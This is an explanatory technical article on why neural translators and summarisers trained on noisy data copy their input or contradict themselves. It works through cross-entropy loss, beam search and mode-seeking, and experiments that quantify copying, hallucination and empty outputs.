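# Input copying and self-contradiction in text generators trained on noisy data, and how they are detected

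## How text generators learn from examples, and the two failures

A text generator is a computer program that takes one piece of text as input and writes another as output. Translation systems, automatic summarisers and chat assistants are all text generators. Modern text generators are neural networks. Developers give the network a very large number of examples and adjust its internal parameters until its outputs resemble those in the examples, rather than writing rules for translating or summarising. The outputs therefore depend heavily on the examples, and in any large collection some examples are wrong.

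Two ways such systems fail are input copying and self-contradiction. In input copying, the generator reproduces all or long stretches of its input when the task is to transform the input or reason over it. For example, a German–English translator might return a German sentence untranslated. In self-contradiction, one output contains two statements that cannot both be true. Bad training examples lead fairly directly to copying, but their link to self-contradiction is less direct.

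### Training on pairs

For translation or summarisation, a training example is a pair: an input and a target, the text that the model should produce for that input. (Many papers call the target the reference.) Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call such tasks directed generation, because the output is "a constrained transformation of the input". The model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input x and the tokens already in place. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ is the product of the steps:

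p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of the targets. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, or log loss, which is the negative logarithm of that product:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The lower the probability the model gives a target token, the more that token adds to the loss, and a token with probability 1 adds nothing. Suppose the input is "Guten Morgen" and the target is "Good morning". If the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.8 and then "morning" 0.9, the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33 (with natural logarithms). Now suppose the training file mistakenly repeats "Guten Morgen" as the target. If the model gives "Guten" a probability of only 0.01 as the first word of the English output, and then "Morgen" 0.9, the loss is 4.61 + 0.11 = 4.71. Training changes the parameters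 to reduce this loss, exactly as it would for the correct target, because the formula doesn't account for whether the target is right.

If anything, the wrong target affects the model more. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each parameter update. For one token the gradient is −∇p/p, where p is the token's current probability, and the paper argues that an incorrect token with a tiny p causes a very large update in an undesired direction. This is somewhat too strong for ordinary networks, which compute a raw score for each token and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Under softmax, ∇p shrinks along with p, and the push on the target token's score is 1 − p. In the example, that is 0.99 for "Guten" and 0.2 for "Good". The push therefore can't exceed 1, but as the paper describes, the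 surprising wrong token still moves the model more than the familiar right one.

A single bad pair among millions hardly matters, but a pattern of bad pairs causes trouble. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) points out that a model trained with log loss has to spread probability over everything that occurs in the targets, since giving zero probability to even one target makes the loss infinite. Suppose one target in ten is a copy of its input, and nothing in the input reveals which. A model that gives copying a probability of 10% then has an average loss of about 0.33 on the choice between copying and translating. A model that gives copying only 1% looks like the better translator but has an average loss of 0.47. The loss is therefore lower for the model that has learned to copy as often as copies occur in the data.

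That calculation assumes a model flexible enough to keep the two behaviours apart. Kang and Hashimoto also give a toy example of a model that isn't. They fit a single bell curve to data in two clusters, one valid and one not, and the best fit under log loss is centred between the clusters, where there are hardly any data.

A high loss is only a rough sign of a bad pair. A token may be improbable because it is wrong, or because the context allows many good continuations. Li and colleagues give the example of a target word "house" where the model has spread its probability over "building", "hotel" and "mansion".

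During training, the model predicts each token after the correct earlier tokens of the target, but in use it has only its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the causes of unreliable output, since errors can build up as the text gets longer.

Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, are first trained with the same loss, but not on paired examples. They learn to predict the next token in ordinary text, using trillions of tokens from the web, according to *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Developers then train them further on labelled examples.

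### From probabilities to text

A trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast, but it can miss the most probable output overall. For example, "The" might have probability 0.6 as the first token and "A" 0.4, while the most probable continuation of "The" has probability 0.1 and that of "A" has 0.9. Greedy decoding would then start with "The" and produce an output with probability 0.06, missing the one that starts with "A" and has probability 0.36.

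Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the k most probable partial outputs at each step and choosing the most probable complete one at the end. With k = 2, it finds the better output in the example. A model's most probable complete output is called the mode. Holtzman and colleagues note that computing the mode exactly is intractable for these networks, so beam search is the usual approximation, especially in translation and other directed tasks.

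Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different texts on different runs. A setting called temperature first sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and near zero it makes sampling equivalent to greedy decoding, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Both methods exclude the many improbable tokens that, taken together, would be drawn often enough to spoil a text.

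### Where wrong targets come from

Developers collect translations from the web because nobody can commission hundreds of millions of them. The pipeline behind ParaCrawl, a large public collection, first matches documents in two languages that seem to be versions of each other. It then matches sentences within those documents and, as *DocHPLT* (2025) describes, discards any sentence without a match. A mistake at either stage pairs sentences that are not translations of each other.

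Such mistakes are frequent in raw data. For *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Khayrallah and Koehn read 200 German–English pairs from the raw ParaCrawl data and judged 23% acceptable. In 41% the sentences did not match, in 20% both were in the same language, and in another 4% they were identical. Khayrallah and Koehn trace untranslated text to navigation menus, copyright notices and partly translated websites, and their experiments showed that untranslated targets can teach a system to copy. Two hundred pairs from one crawl give only a rough picture, and they warn that the proportions depend heavily on how the crawling and extraction work. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), a broader audit, also reports that on average two-thirds of the pairs sampled from WikiMatrix, a collection mined from Wikipedia, were misaligned, and that 15 of 205 language samples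 across several collections contained no correct sentences.

Developers filter this material before training, often by scoring how similar the two halves of each pair are in meaning and keeping the highest-scoring pairs. This favors copies, because when one encoder scores both languages, a sentence is most similar to itself. Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025), in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, ranked English, Sinhala and Tamil pairs with three such encoders. The pairs that XLM-R, one of the three, ranked highest were mostly short and full of text common to both sides, such as numbers, acronyms and web addresses. One of their noisy examples is a camera specification whose Tamil half leaves a whole parenthesis in English and gives a different number of megapixels. Partial copies like this one are harder to deal with than exact copies,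 which are easy to delete. Some copying is also legitimate, since names, including many country names, look the same in two languages.

Summarisation data go wrong in another way, because their targets are usually good sentences written for a different purpose. XSum pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with the introductory sentence that the journalist put above it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) report in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that such sentences often contain true information that the article lacks. Gigaword pairs the opening of a news story with its headline. Kang and Hashimoto give an example in which the headline says that a Microsoft upgrade becomes available on "Thursday", a day that the input never mentions. They classified 300 of these headlines by hand and found that 35% required new facts. A model can give "Thursday" a high probability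 only by learning to supply days of the week that it cannot get from the input.

This habit might also contribute to self-contradiction, since a model that guesses a date twice in one text may guess differently the second time. The link is indirect, though, because the model conditions each token on those it has already generated, including its first guess.

### One source, four outputs

Suppose a text generator has to summarise this invented news item: "The Mill Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. The council expects repairs to take six weeks."

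| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| Good summary | Cracks have closed the Mill Lane footbridge, and repairs should take six weeks. |
| Copy | The Mill Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. The council expects repairs to take six weeks. |
| Self-contradiction | The Mill Lane footbridge closed on 3 March because of cracks. It has stayed open since February without a break. |
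| Unsupported detail | The Mill Lane footbridge, which opened in 1962, has closed because of cracks. |

Researchers call generated content a hallucination if the input contradicts it or does not support it. Maynez and colleagues introduced the terms for the two cases, and Ji and colleagues give the usual definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. The claim that the footbridge stayed open is another example. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the input neither supports nor contradicts, such as the year 1962.

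A detail that is missing from the input, such as the year 1962, may still be correct. An output is faithful if it agrees with the input and factual if it agrees with the world, and it can be one without the other. Maynez and colleagues found a summariser that correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016 although the article gave no year. They defend such additions, called extrinsic hallucinations, when they are true and improve the summary. In their human evaluation, however, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

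The copy in the table passes all of these tests because it doesn't contradict the source and adds nothing to it. If faithfulness means staying consistent with the source, as Ji and colleagues define it, then a perfect copy is perfectly faithful, and no summary can be more faithful. But the copy is useless to a reader who wanted a shorter version. Similarly, an untranslated sentence fully preserves the meaning of the original but is useless as a translation. In both cases the generator has failed to do the task, and a measure of faithfulness doesn't detect that. The overlap rate does detect copying. It is the share of word or token sequences of a given length in the output that also occur in the input, and it is 100% for the copy in the table.

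### Three kinds of contradiction

The word "contradiction" covers three situations that call for different comparisons. A summary contradicts its source if it says the repairs took ten weeks and the source gives a different length, and a checker needs the source to detect this. A summary contradicts itself if it says the bridge closed in March and stayed open throughout, which a reader can notice without the source. The third situation is disagreement between outputs, where a model samples two summaries of the same item and may date the bridge to 1962 in one and 1974 in the other. Each summary can be coherent on its own, so a user who sees only one has no sign that anything is wrong.

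Hallucination and self-contradiction often occur together. A consistent source cannot support both halves of a contradiction, so a summary that contradicts itself must contain at least one hallucination. But it need not contradict the source. For example, if the source doesn't give the opening year, a summary that gives it as both 1962 and 1974 contradicts only itself.

Published terminology does not always follow these distinctions. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) use "self-contradiction" for a conflict between two sentences that a model generates separately from the same context, which the definitions above call disagreement between outputs. In one example, ChatGPT calls the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles in one sentence and the fourth in the other. They report such conflicts for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences.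 This figure measures how often a second attempt conflicts with the first, not how often a reader meets a contradiction within one text. In both cases, as they point out, at least one of the two contradictory statements must be false.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates intrinsic hallucination with a summary that gives one person two different birth years. Such a summary contradicts itself whatever the article being summarized says. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts logical inconsistency within a response as a failure of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues use separate names for conflict with the input, with the model's own earlier text, and with established facts. Their example of the second is an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, that begins with Adam Silver and ends with his predecessor,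 Stern.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data. This matters for research on noisy data because a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is not hallucinating under this definition, though it is under the older, input-based one if the input does not support the claim. Differences in scores between benchmarks therefore partly reflect different definitions rather than different methods, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes.

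### What an entailment model does

Many automatic detectors use an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). With the news item as premise, an ideal entailment model would return "entailment" for the good summary, "contradiction" for the claim that the bridge stayed open, and "neutral" for the year 1962. It would also return "entailment" for the copy, with maximum confidence.

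To find a self-contradiction, the same classifier has to compare the output's sentences with one another. A detector that uses only the source as premise can still flag the footbridge summary, but only because the summary conflicts with the source. If the source gave no opening year and a summary gave two different ones, the detector would label both "neutral" and miss the contradiction between them.

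Entailment classifiers make mistakes, and their labels do not always show whether a text is faithful to its source. Ji and colleagues give the example of the premise "Putin is president" and the hypothesis "Putin is U.S. president". Annotators might label this pair neutral or entailed, although the premise does not support "U.S."

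## Untranslated training sentences teach translation systems to copy, 2018

In 2018 two research groups traced input copying in neural translation systems to training examples in which the source sentence had been copied instead of translated. Khayrallah and Koehn, of Johns Hopkins University, added such examples to clean data and measured how much the translations worsened. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues at Facebook AI Research found that standard training sets already contained copies, and explained how a small share of them could worsen the output.

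### Noise added to clean data

Khayrallah and Koehn doubled a clean German–English training set by adding raw text from ParaCrawl, a web crawl. An older, statistical translation system gained 1.2 points on BLEU, the usual quality score, while a neural system lost 9.9.

Khayrallah and Koehn checked 200 crawled pairs by hand and found several possible causes. In 41% of the pairs the sentences did not match, and 4% were untranslated, with identical text on both sides. Another 20% had both sides in one language (half of them German, half English), 3% involved a third language, 6% were fragments of at most five tokens, and 2% were markup, code or random bytes. Because a real crawl mixes these problems, they made the main kinds separately and added them one at a time.

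BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a system's translations match human ones. It takes the share of the output's word sequences of length one, two, three and four that also occur in the human translations (p₁ to p₄), and combines the four shares over the whole test set:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for output shorter than the human translation, and equals 1 otherwise. A German sentence left in German shares little with its English translation beyond names, numbers and punctuation, so a system that only copies scores close to zero.

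The clean data came from European Parliament proceedings, news commentary and EU press releases, with about 83 million tokens in each language. The test set was 3,004 news sentences. The neural system was a recurrent network, which reads and writes a sentence one token at a time. It had an attention mechanism that reweights the input words at each output step. The statistical system translated phrase by phrase. It looked up candidates in a table of phrase pairs extracted from the training data and combined their scores with scores from a separate model of fluent English.

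Khayrallah and Koehn added each kind of noise in amounts equal to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the clean corpus. They kept all the clean pairs, so at 100%, half of the training data was noise.

| Noise added | Neural, 5% | Neural, 100% | Statistical, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Sentences paired at random | 26.5 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| German words in random order | 26.9 | 25.5 | 23.7 |
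| English words in random order | 27.0 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| French instead of German inputs | 26.9 | 26.8 | 23.8 |
| French instead of English targets | 26.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| English sentences copied to the input side | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.5 |
| German sentences copied to the target side | 17.6 | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Raw crawl | 27.4 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

They also added short segments, like the entries of a bilingual dictionary, which made little difference and sometimes helped slightly.

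Copying German sentences to the target side did by far the most damage. The neural system's score fell from 27.2 to 17.6 with 5% of this noise, to 11.2 with 10%, to 5.6 with 20%, and to 3.2 with 50% or more. No other type of artificial noise lowered its score by more than 2.2 points, even at 100%. Copied sentences lowered the statistical system's score by at most 2.9 points.

A low BLEU score doesn't show what went wrong, so Khayrallah and Koehn also compared the outputs with their inputs. With 20% copied targets, 60% of the neural system's outputs were exact copies of the German source. Partial copying began with less noise. They counted the edits needed to turn each output into the English reference and into the German source, and with only 10% noise, 57% of the outputs were closer to the source. The statistical system never produced more than one exact copy.

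Copies might account for much of the damage from the raw crawl. If 4% of crawled pairs are identical on both sides, adding as much crawled data as clean data adds copies equal to about 4% of the clean corpus. Adding the crawl lowered the score by 9.9 points, and adding artificial copies equal to 5% of the clean corpus lowered it by 9.6. The similarity is only suggestive, because the 4% figure comes from just eight of 200 pairs. Crawled copies are also often menus and copyright notices, which resemble news sentences less than copied parliamentary speeches do.

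In the experiment with French targets, half of all the targets were French at 100% noise, but only 6.7% of the outputs were. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to subject matter. The French pairs came from a separate collection of EU publications, and the news sentences in the test looked more like the clean data. The copied pairs reused German sentences from the clean corpus, so the network was trained on the same sort of German input with sometimes an English target and sometimes a German one, and nothing in the input indicated which to expect.

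### Why copies on the input side do little harm

In the table, the neural system lost 24 points when half of the training pairs had German on both sides, but only 0.3 points when half had English on both sides.

The reason is that training adjusts the probability of a target given its input. Pairs with English on both sides teach the system to copy English, but the test contains only German inputs, and every German input in the training data still has an English translation as its target. Pairs with German on both sides teach the system to copy the language it has to translate. At 5% noise, about one German input in 21 has a copy as its target, and at 100% half of them do.

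Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, tested how well a network keeps copying separate from translating. They trained an English–French system partly on French sentences paired with themselves, then gave it unseen French sentences that it was supposed to copy. The average loss was 0.33, compared with 58.52 for real English inputs, so the system copied French with almost no uncertainty and still translated English. They had tagged every French word on the input side, which made the separation easier because the system could not confuse the French word "resume" with the English one.

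Developers had already used this harmless kind of copy deliberately. Text in the target language is usually plentiful even where translations are scarce. In 2017 Currey, Miceli Barone and Heafield, in *Copied Monolingual Data Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, paired such text with itself and added it to training data made up of genuine translations and back-translations, which are pairs whose input side is a machine translation of the target. For English and Turkish there were 207,373 genuine pairs and about twice as many copied ones.

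Adding the copies raised BLEU from 12.8 to 14.0 for English into Turkish and from 34.5 to 35.7 for Romanian into English. For English and German, with almost six million genuine pairs, the copies neither helped nor hurt. To test whether the gain came simply from giving good text more weight, Currey and colleagues trained another English–Turkish system with the back-translations included twice and no copies. It scored 13.1, so the copies themselves accounted for almost a point of the gain.

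Part of the benefit came from better copying. Some words, mostly names, should be the same in both languages. The share of these words that the systems copied unchanged rose from 71.5% to 78.5% for English into Romanian, and from 85.3% to 91.5% for Romanian into English. Without the copied data, the Romanian–English system turned the name of a musical group, Les Dissonances, into "Les Dissonville".

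Burlot and Yvon found smaller gains when they used plain copies to adapt a system to parliamentary text. On one test set, copies added 0.4 points for French and 0.8 for German, while back-translation added about 2.1 and 1.6. Deleting and reordering some of the input words improved the German results further, apparently because restoring a damaged sentence is better training for translation than repeating an intact one. Copied text is therefore an easy way to supplement scarce translations, provided it is in the target language.

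### How search multiplies a few copies

Ott and colleagues found that two standard translation training sets contained source sentences copied in place of their translations. They had sampled many translations from an English–French model and plotted each one's probability against its BLEU score. One cluster had very high probability and very low BLEU. It came from an English sentence about a television series, which the model had left almost entirely in English.

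To look for such copies in the training data, Ott and colleagues used a simple overlap test. It takes the set S of distinct words in the source and the set T of distinct words in the target, leaving out numbers and punctuation, and divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either:

overlap = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

A pair counts as a copy if the overlap is at least 50%. If both sentences have n distinct words and share k of them, the overlap is k / (2n − k), so it reaches 50% only when they share two thirds of their words. A target that leaves half of its words untranslated has an overlap of one third, so the test does not count it as a copy. The test also misses pairs with different German text on each side, which Khayrallah and Koehn found to be more common in raw crawl than exact copies, and it flags some legitimate pairs, such as lists of names.

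By this test, copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in the 2014 English–German and English–French collections from WMT, an annual translation competition. The test sets contained no copies. Many researchers trained their systems on these collections.

The trained English–French system copied more often than that, and the rate rose with the beam width, the k of beam search:

| Beam width | Outputs that are copies |
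|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% |

The system translated well enough that, in a blind comparison, professional translators preferred its output to the human reference 46.4% of the time and preferred the reference 42.0% of the time.

In a controlled test, Ott and colleagues trained English–German systems on 270,000 pairs of news commentary that contained no copies, after replacing a chosen share of the target sentences with their sources. Replacing 1% lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% cut the score by more than half at every width they tried except 1. Widening the beam mostly produced more copies, rather than the better translations it is meant to find.

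When source sentences were scored as if they were the output, the English–French model gave the first copied word a very low average probability, about equal to the proportion of copies in the training data. After three copied words, the average probability of each next one was almost 1. This makes sense because when a French output starts with several words of the English source, nearly all the training pairs that started that way were copies to the end.

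A narrow beam usually drops the copy at its first word, which is improbable. A wide beam is more likely to keep it, and because the steps that follow are nearly certain, the whole copy can end up more probable than any single translation. In phrase-by-phrase translation, copying one phrase does little to raise the chance of copying the next, so the system has to choose the rarer option again for each phrase. This is probably one reason the statistical system held up so well.

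There are two possible explanations for systems that copy more than their training data do. Khayrallah and Koehn suggested that the network overfits, learning the copied part of the data too well. In their runs with copied targets, BLEU on held-out sentences rose early in training and then fell. But they noted that they measured BLEU with beam search, so the curve reflects both what the network had learned and how the search affected its output.

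Ott and colleagues separated the models' own tendency to copy from the effect of search by sampling outputs at random, without search. When the training data contained few copies, exact copies were too rare in the samples, but the rate matched the training data once partial copies were included. Log loss rewards this match, so the excess copying can be attributed to search. Search could also explain why copies made up 60% of the outputs in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment, where they had added copies equal to 20% of the original data, or one pair in six of the resulting training set. But the two groups used different networks and data, so overfitting may also have contributed.

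### Removing copies from the data or the output

Ott and colleagues tried two remedies on the full 2017 English–German collection of 5.9 million pairs. First, they filtered the data by training a model on the clean news commentary, scoring every pair with it, and removing the pairs with the lowest probability, which left about four million. Second, they applied the overlap test to the system's own output during decoding, discarding any completed beam search candidate that overlapped the source by 50% or more.

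Each remedy greatly reduced the loss at wide beams. Using both gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU above the original system. Unlike the filter, the constraint needs no retraining, but it discards correct outputs that consist mostly of names, and it can help only when the beam also contains a proper translation. The filter removed almost a third of the data, far more than the copies, so removing copies may not account for all of its benefit.

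The same difficulty affects newer evidence on filtering. In *ReMova*, Pilinka, Kliujeŭ and colleagues (2026) trained three English–Belarusian translators on cleaned data, and again on the same amount of unfiltered data from the same sources. Cleaning added 2.0 BLEU points for NLLB (a dedicated translation network), 3.6 for Gemma 4 (a general language model) and 4.4 for TranslateGemma (a language model specialised in translation). TranslateGemma's results show why one score isn't enough. Training on unfiltered data raised its BLEU from 25.0 to 28.3 but lowered its score on COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings of translations, from 89.6 to 87.3.

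These are large effects for models already trained on vast amounts of text, but untranslated copies probably contributed little to them. In one of the source collections, the main filter removed 692 pairs for spelling or non-standard orthography, 231 as duplicates, and only 23 for the wrong language or a mismatch in length. Much of the cleaning dealt with Belarusian's two competing written standards.

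Filtering doesn't always help. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), removing low-quality pairs from a language model's translation data raised BLEU from 9.6 to 24.2 for English into Chinese, but only from 35.9 to 36.2 for English into Indonesian. Translation into English did not improve.

### Untranslated output from language models

Most developers now build translators on large language models, which receive the task as an instruction but still sometimes fail to translate. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Guerreiro and colleagues examined 100 translation directions and found that the language models' failures were mostly output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate.

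In large commercial models such failures had become rare by 2025. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max translate about four million English sentences into 11 languages. A panel of AI judges and then professional linguists confirmed 5,435 serious failures of all kinds in some 16 million translations, or about one in 3,000. Inputs under 50 characters had the highest failure rate, about 0.24%. Most failures were translations into a wrong language or additions that the source did not support, and a minority were untranslated text.

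Wu and colleagues count paraphrases in the source language as untranslated content, as well as copies. Overlap tests handle these paraphrases badly. In one example the input was "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah" and the supposed Chinese translation was "Honestly, I liked you. Blah blah blah." The test from 2018 finds an overlap of four words in seven if it ignores capital letters, enough to count as a copy, but three in nine if it doesn't. Text identical to the input may be correct if it is a brand name, so Wu and colleagues asked the AI judges to decide those cases.

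Open models fail more often, and the wording of the prompt matters a lot. In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran 12 open models on 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs and used automatic language identification to find output in the wrong language. The samples they checked by hand were mostly in English or the source language. One prompt gave only the names of the two languages and the source text. Another told the model to translate the text and output only the translation.

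| Model | Wrong language, names only | Wrong language, explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 0.5% |
| T5Gemma XL | 25.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The figures in the middle column overstate the failure to translate. Gemma 3 added explanations to 97% of its outputs under that prompt, and a correct translation surrounded by English commentary can be classified as English. Some outputs also repeat the source sentence before translating it, so they contain a copy but still complete the task.

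A clear instruction to translate does not help a model that does not know the target language. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025), LlaMAX, a multilingual model, failed on more than 99% of the English sentences it was asked to translate into Turkish or Japanese. The language models in that study usually failed by writing in the wrong language or returning the English sentence unchanged.

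Quality scores can miss copied or wrong-language output. COMET does not penalise output in the wrong language, according to *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), and may rate a Russian translation highly when the user asked for Ukrainian. An evaluation therefore needs separate checks for the output's language and its overlap with the source.

The cause also seems to differ from the cause in 2018. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 2 2B, a small model, with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as thousands of features, few of them active at once. They found 45 features that were active in most translation prompts and pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the sentence. Switching off such features in one late layer raised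 the failure rate for English into Chinese by 48 percentage points. Failures included empty outputs, unexpected languages and repetitions of the source. Amplifying a single feature lowered the rate from 19% to 10% for Chinese and from 42% to 29% for Arabic.

If a stronger internal signal or a clearer prompt is enough to make a model translate, the model already had the ability but did not start the task. The recurrent networks of 2018, by contrast, had learned from their training pairs that a German sentence is sometimes the right output for a German input. Copied text in language models' training data may still contribute to their failures, but these experiments changed the models' behaviour without changing that data.

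## Why a rare copy can be the most probable output, 2018 to 2023

A translation model trained on data with 1% copies can give the copy of a sentence a higher probability than any single translation of it, even though translations as a group have 99%. The translations differ in wording and divide the 99% among them, whereas the copy is always the same text. Ott and colleagues noted in 2018 that even a model that matched its training data perfectly might therefore return a copy. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, developed this into a general argument about decoding methods that look for the mode. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the technical name for such methods.)

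### How much noise a perfect model tolerates

Suppose that a fraction e of the targets for some input are copies, and that the rest spread evenly over N good translations. A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives the copy a probability of e and each translation (1 − e)/N. The copy is the mode when

e > (1 − e)/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives eN > 1 − e. Adding e to both sides gives e(N + 1) > 1, so the condition is

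e > 1/(N + 1)

If 1% of the training examples are copies, the copy becomes the most probable output once N, the number of equally likely translations, passes 99. A sentence with only seven places where two wordings are equally good has 2⁷ = 128 translations. A bigger network or longer training would not help, because the model in this calculation already matches the distribution of its training data exactly, including the copies.

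Yoshida and colleagues allow for M equally likely bad outputs instead of one. Each then has probability e/M, and is more probable than any good output when e > 1/(1 + N/M). With ten possible bad outputs and a simple sentence that has 20 valid translations, a correct translation stays the mode as long as the noise is below one third. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ valid abstracts and the same number of bad ones as before, a valid abstract stays the mode only if the noise is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the mode of a perfect model would be a bad abstract, but samples from that model would almost never include one.

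The number of different bad outputs matters as much as their total share, so Yoshida and colleagues describe noise by its entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. The entropy of N equally likely outputs is log₂ N bits, or 4.3 bits for the 20 translations and 100 bits for the abstracts. Copy noise has zero entropy for any given input because an input has only one exact copy.

Some good translations are more likely than others, which makes it harder for a copy to become the most probable output. If the most common good translation makes up a share q of the good ones, copies have to exceed q/(1 + q) of the targets to overtake it. Ott and colleagues found a short sentence, "(The President cut off the speaker)", almost 800 times in their English–French training data, with 36 different translations. The most common of these must have a share of at least 1/36, so copies would have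 to make up at least 2.7% of the targets to overtake it. Longer sentences have far more translations, so a smaller share of copies is enough.

### The same result word by word

The first word of a copy is improbable and the later ones are nearly certain, as Ott and colleagues measured. Take a 20-word copy with a probability of 0.01 for its first word and 0.98 for each later word:

0.01 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.0068

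If the words of a 20-word translation have a geometric mean probability of 0.7, the translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, and the copy is more than eight times as probable. If the mean is 0.8, the translation has a probability of 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115 and is more probable than the copy. Longer sentences favor the copy, because it contains only one improbable word at any length, while a translation loses probability wherever another wording was possible.

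| Length | Copy | Translation averaging 0.7 | Translation averaging 0.8 | Average needed to match the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.0083 | 0.0282 | 0.1074 | 0.62 |
| 20 words | 0.0068 | 0.0008 | 0.0115 | 0.78 |
| 40 words | 0.0045 | 0.0000006 | 0.0001 | 0.87 |

If a translation averages a probability of 0.7 per word, the copy is less probable than the translation for the first 13 words and more probable from the 14th, so a narrow beam drops the copy before it overtakes. In the English–French model, only 20% of the tokens that beam search chose had a probability below 0.7, so most translations would stay more probable than the copy. This is consistent with copies making up only about 3% of that model's outputs.

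A common correction for beam search's bias towards short outputs is to divide each output's log-probability by its length. Yoshida and colleagues point out that this doesn't help against copies, because a copy is about as long as a translation.

### What exact search finds

Beam search often misses the most probable output, called the mode, so its results are poor evidence of what the mode is. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed how to find the mode with certainty. Adding a token to a partial output can only lower its probability, so if the search has already found a complete output with a probability of 1 in 5,000, it can drop every partial output below that, along with all its continuations. The search starts with the probability of the beam search result as its threshold, follows one partial output at a time to the end, and raises the threshold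 whenever it finds a more probable complete output. When no partial output remains above the threshold, the best complete output found is the mode.

They ran exact search on 2,169 English news sentences with a standard English–German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was the empty translation. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search with a width of 10 missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences and produced better translations as a result, scoring 30.3 BLEU compared with 2.1 for exact search.

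The same calculation applies to empty outputs, because there is only one empty text, while the number of good translations grows with length. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with a Chinese–English model, whose most probable output was empty for 57.7% of 2,002 sentences. This share rose with sentence length, even though the probability of an empty output stayed near 1 in 10,000 and fell slightly. That probability should have risen if the model had simply learned to skip long sentences. Instead, individual good translations became less probable as length increased, as the derivation predicts.

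Empty targets do occur in training data. In the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) counted them in the German–English part of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. About 0.39% of its 1.9 million pairs have German text but no English. At that rate, the empty output is more probable than any single translation of a sentence that involves more than eight two-way choices of wording. Developers can easily delete such pairs, but truncated targets are harder to find. In one pair, a German clause meaning "and the lyrics continue" has the English target "And".

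The largest models in these experiments were three versions of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The original had learned only to continue text, while Alpaca and Guanaco were further trained to follow instructions. The mode, or most probable output, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions with the original, 16.0% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Of ten randomly selected non-empty modes from the original LLaMA, four repeated all or part of the prompt, and two of ten from Guanaco were phrases copied from the prompt.

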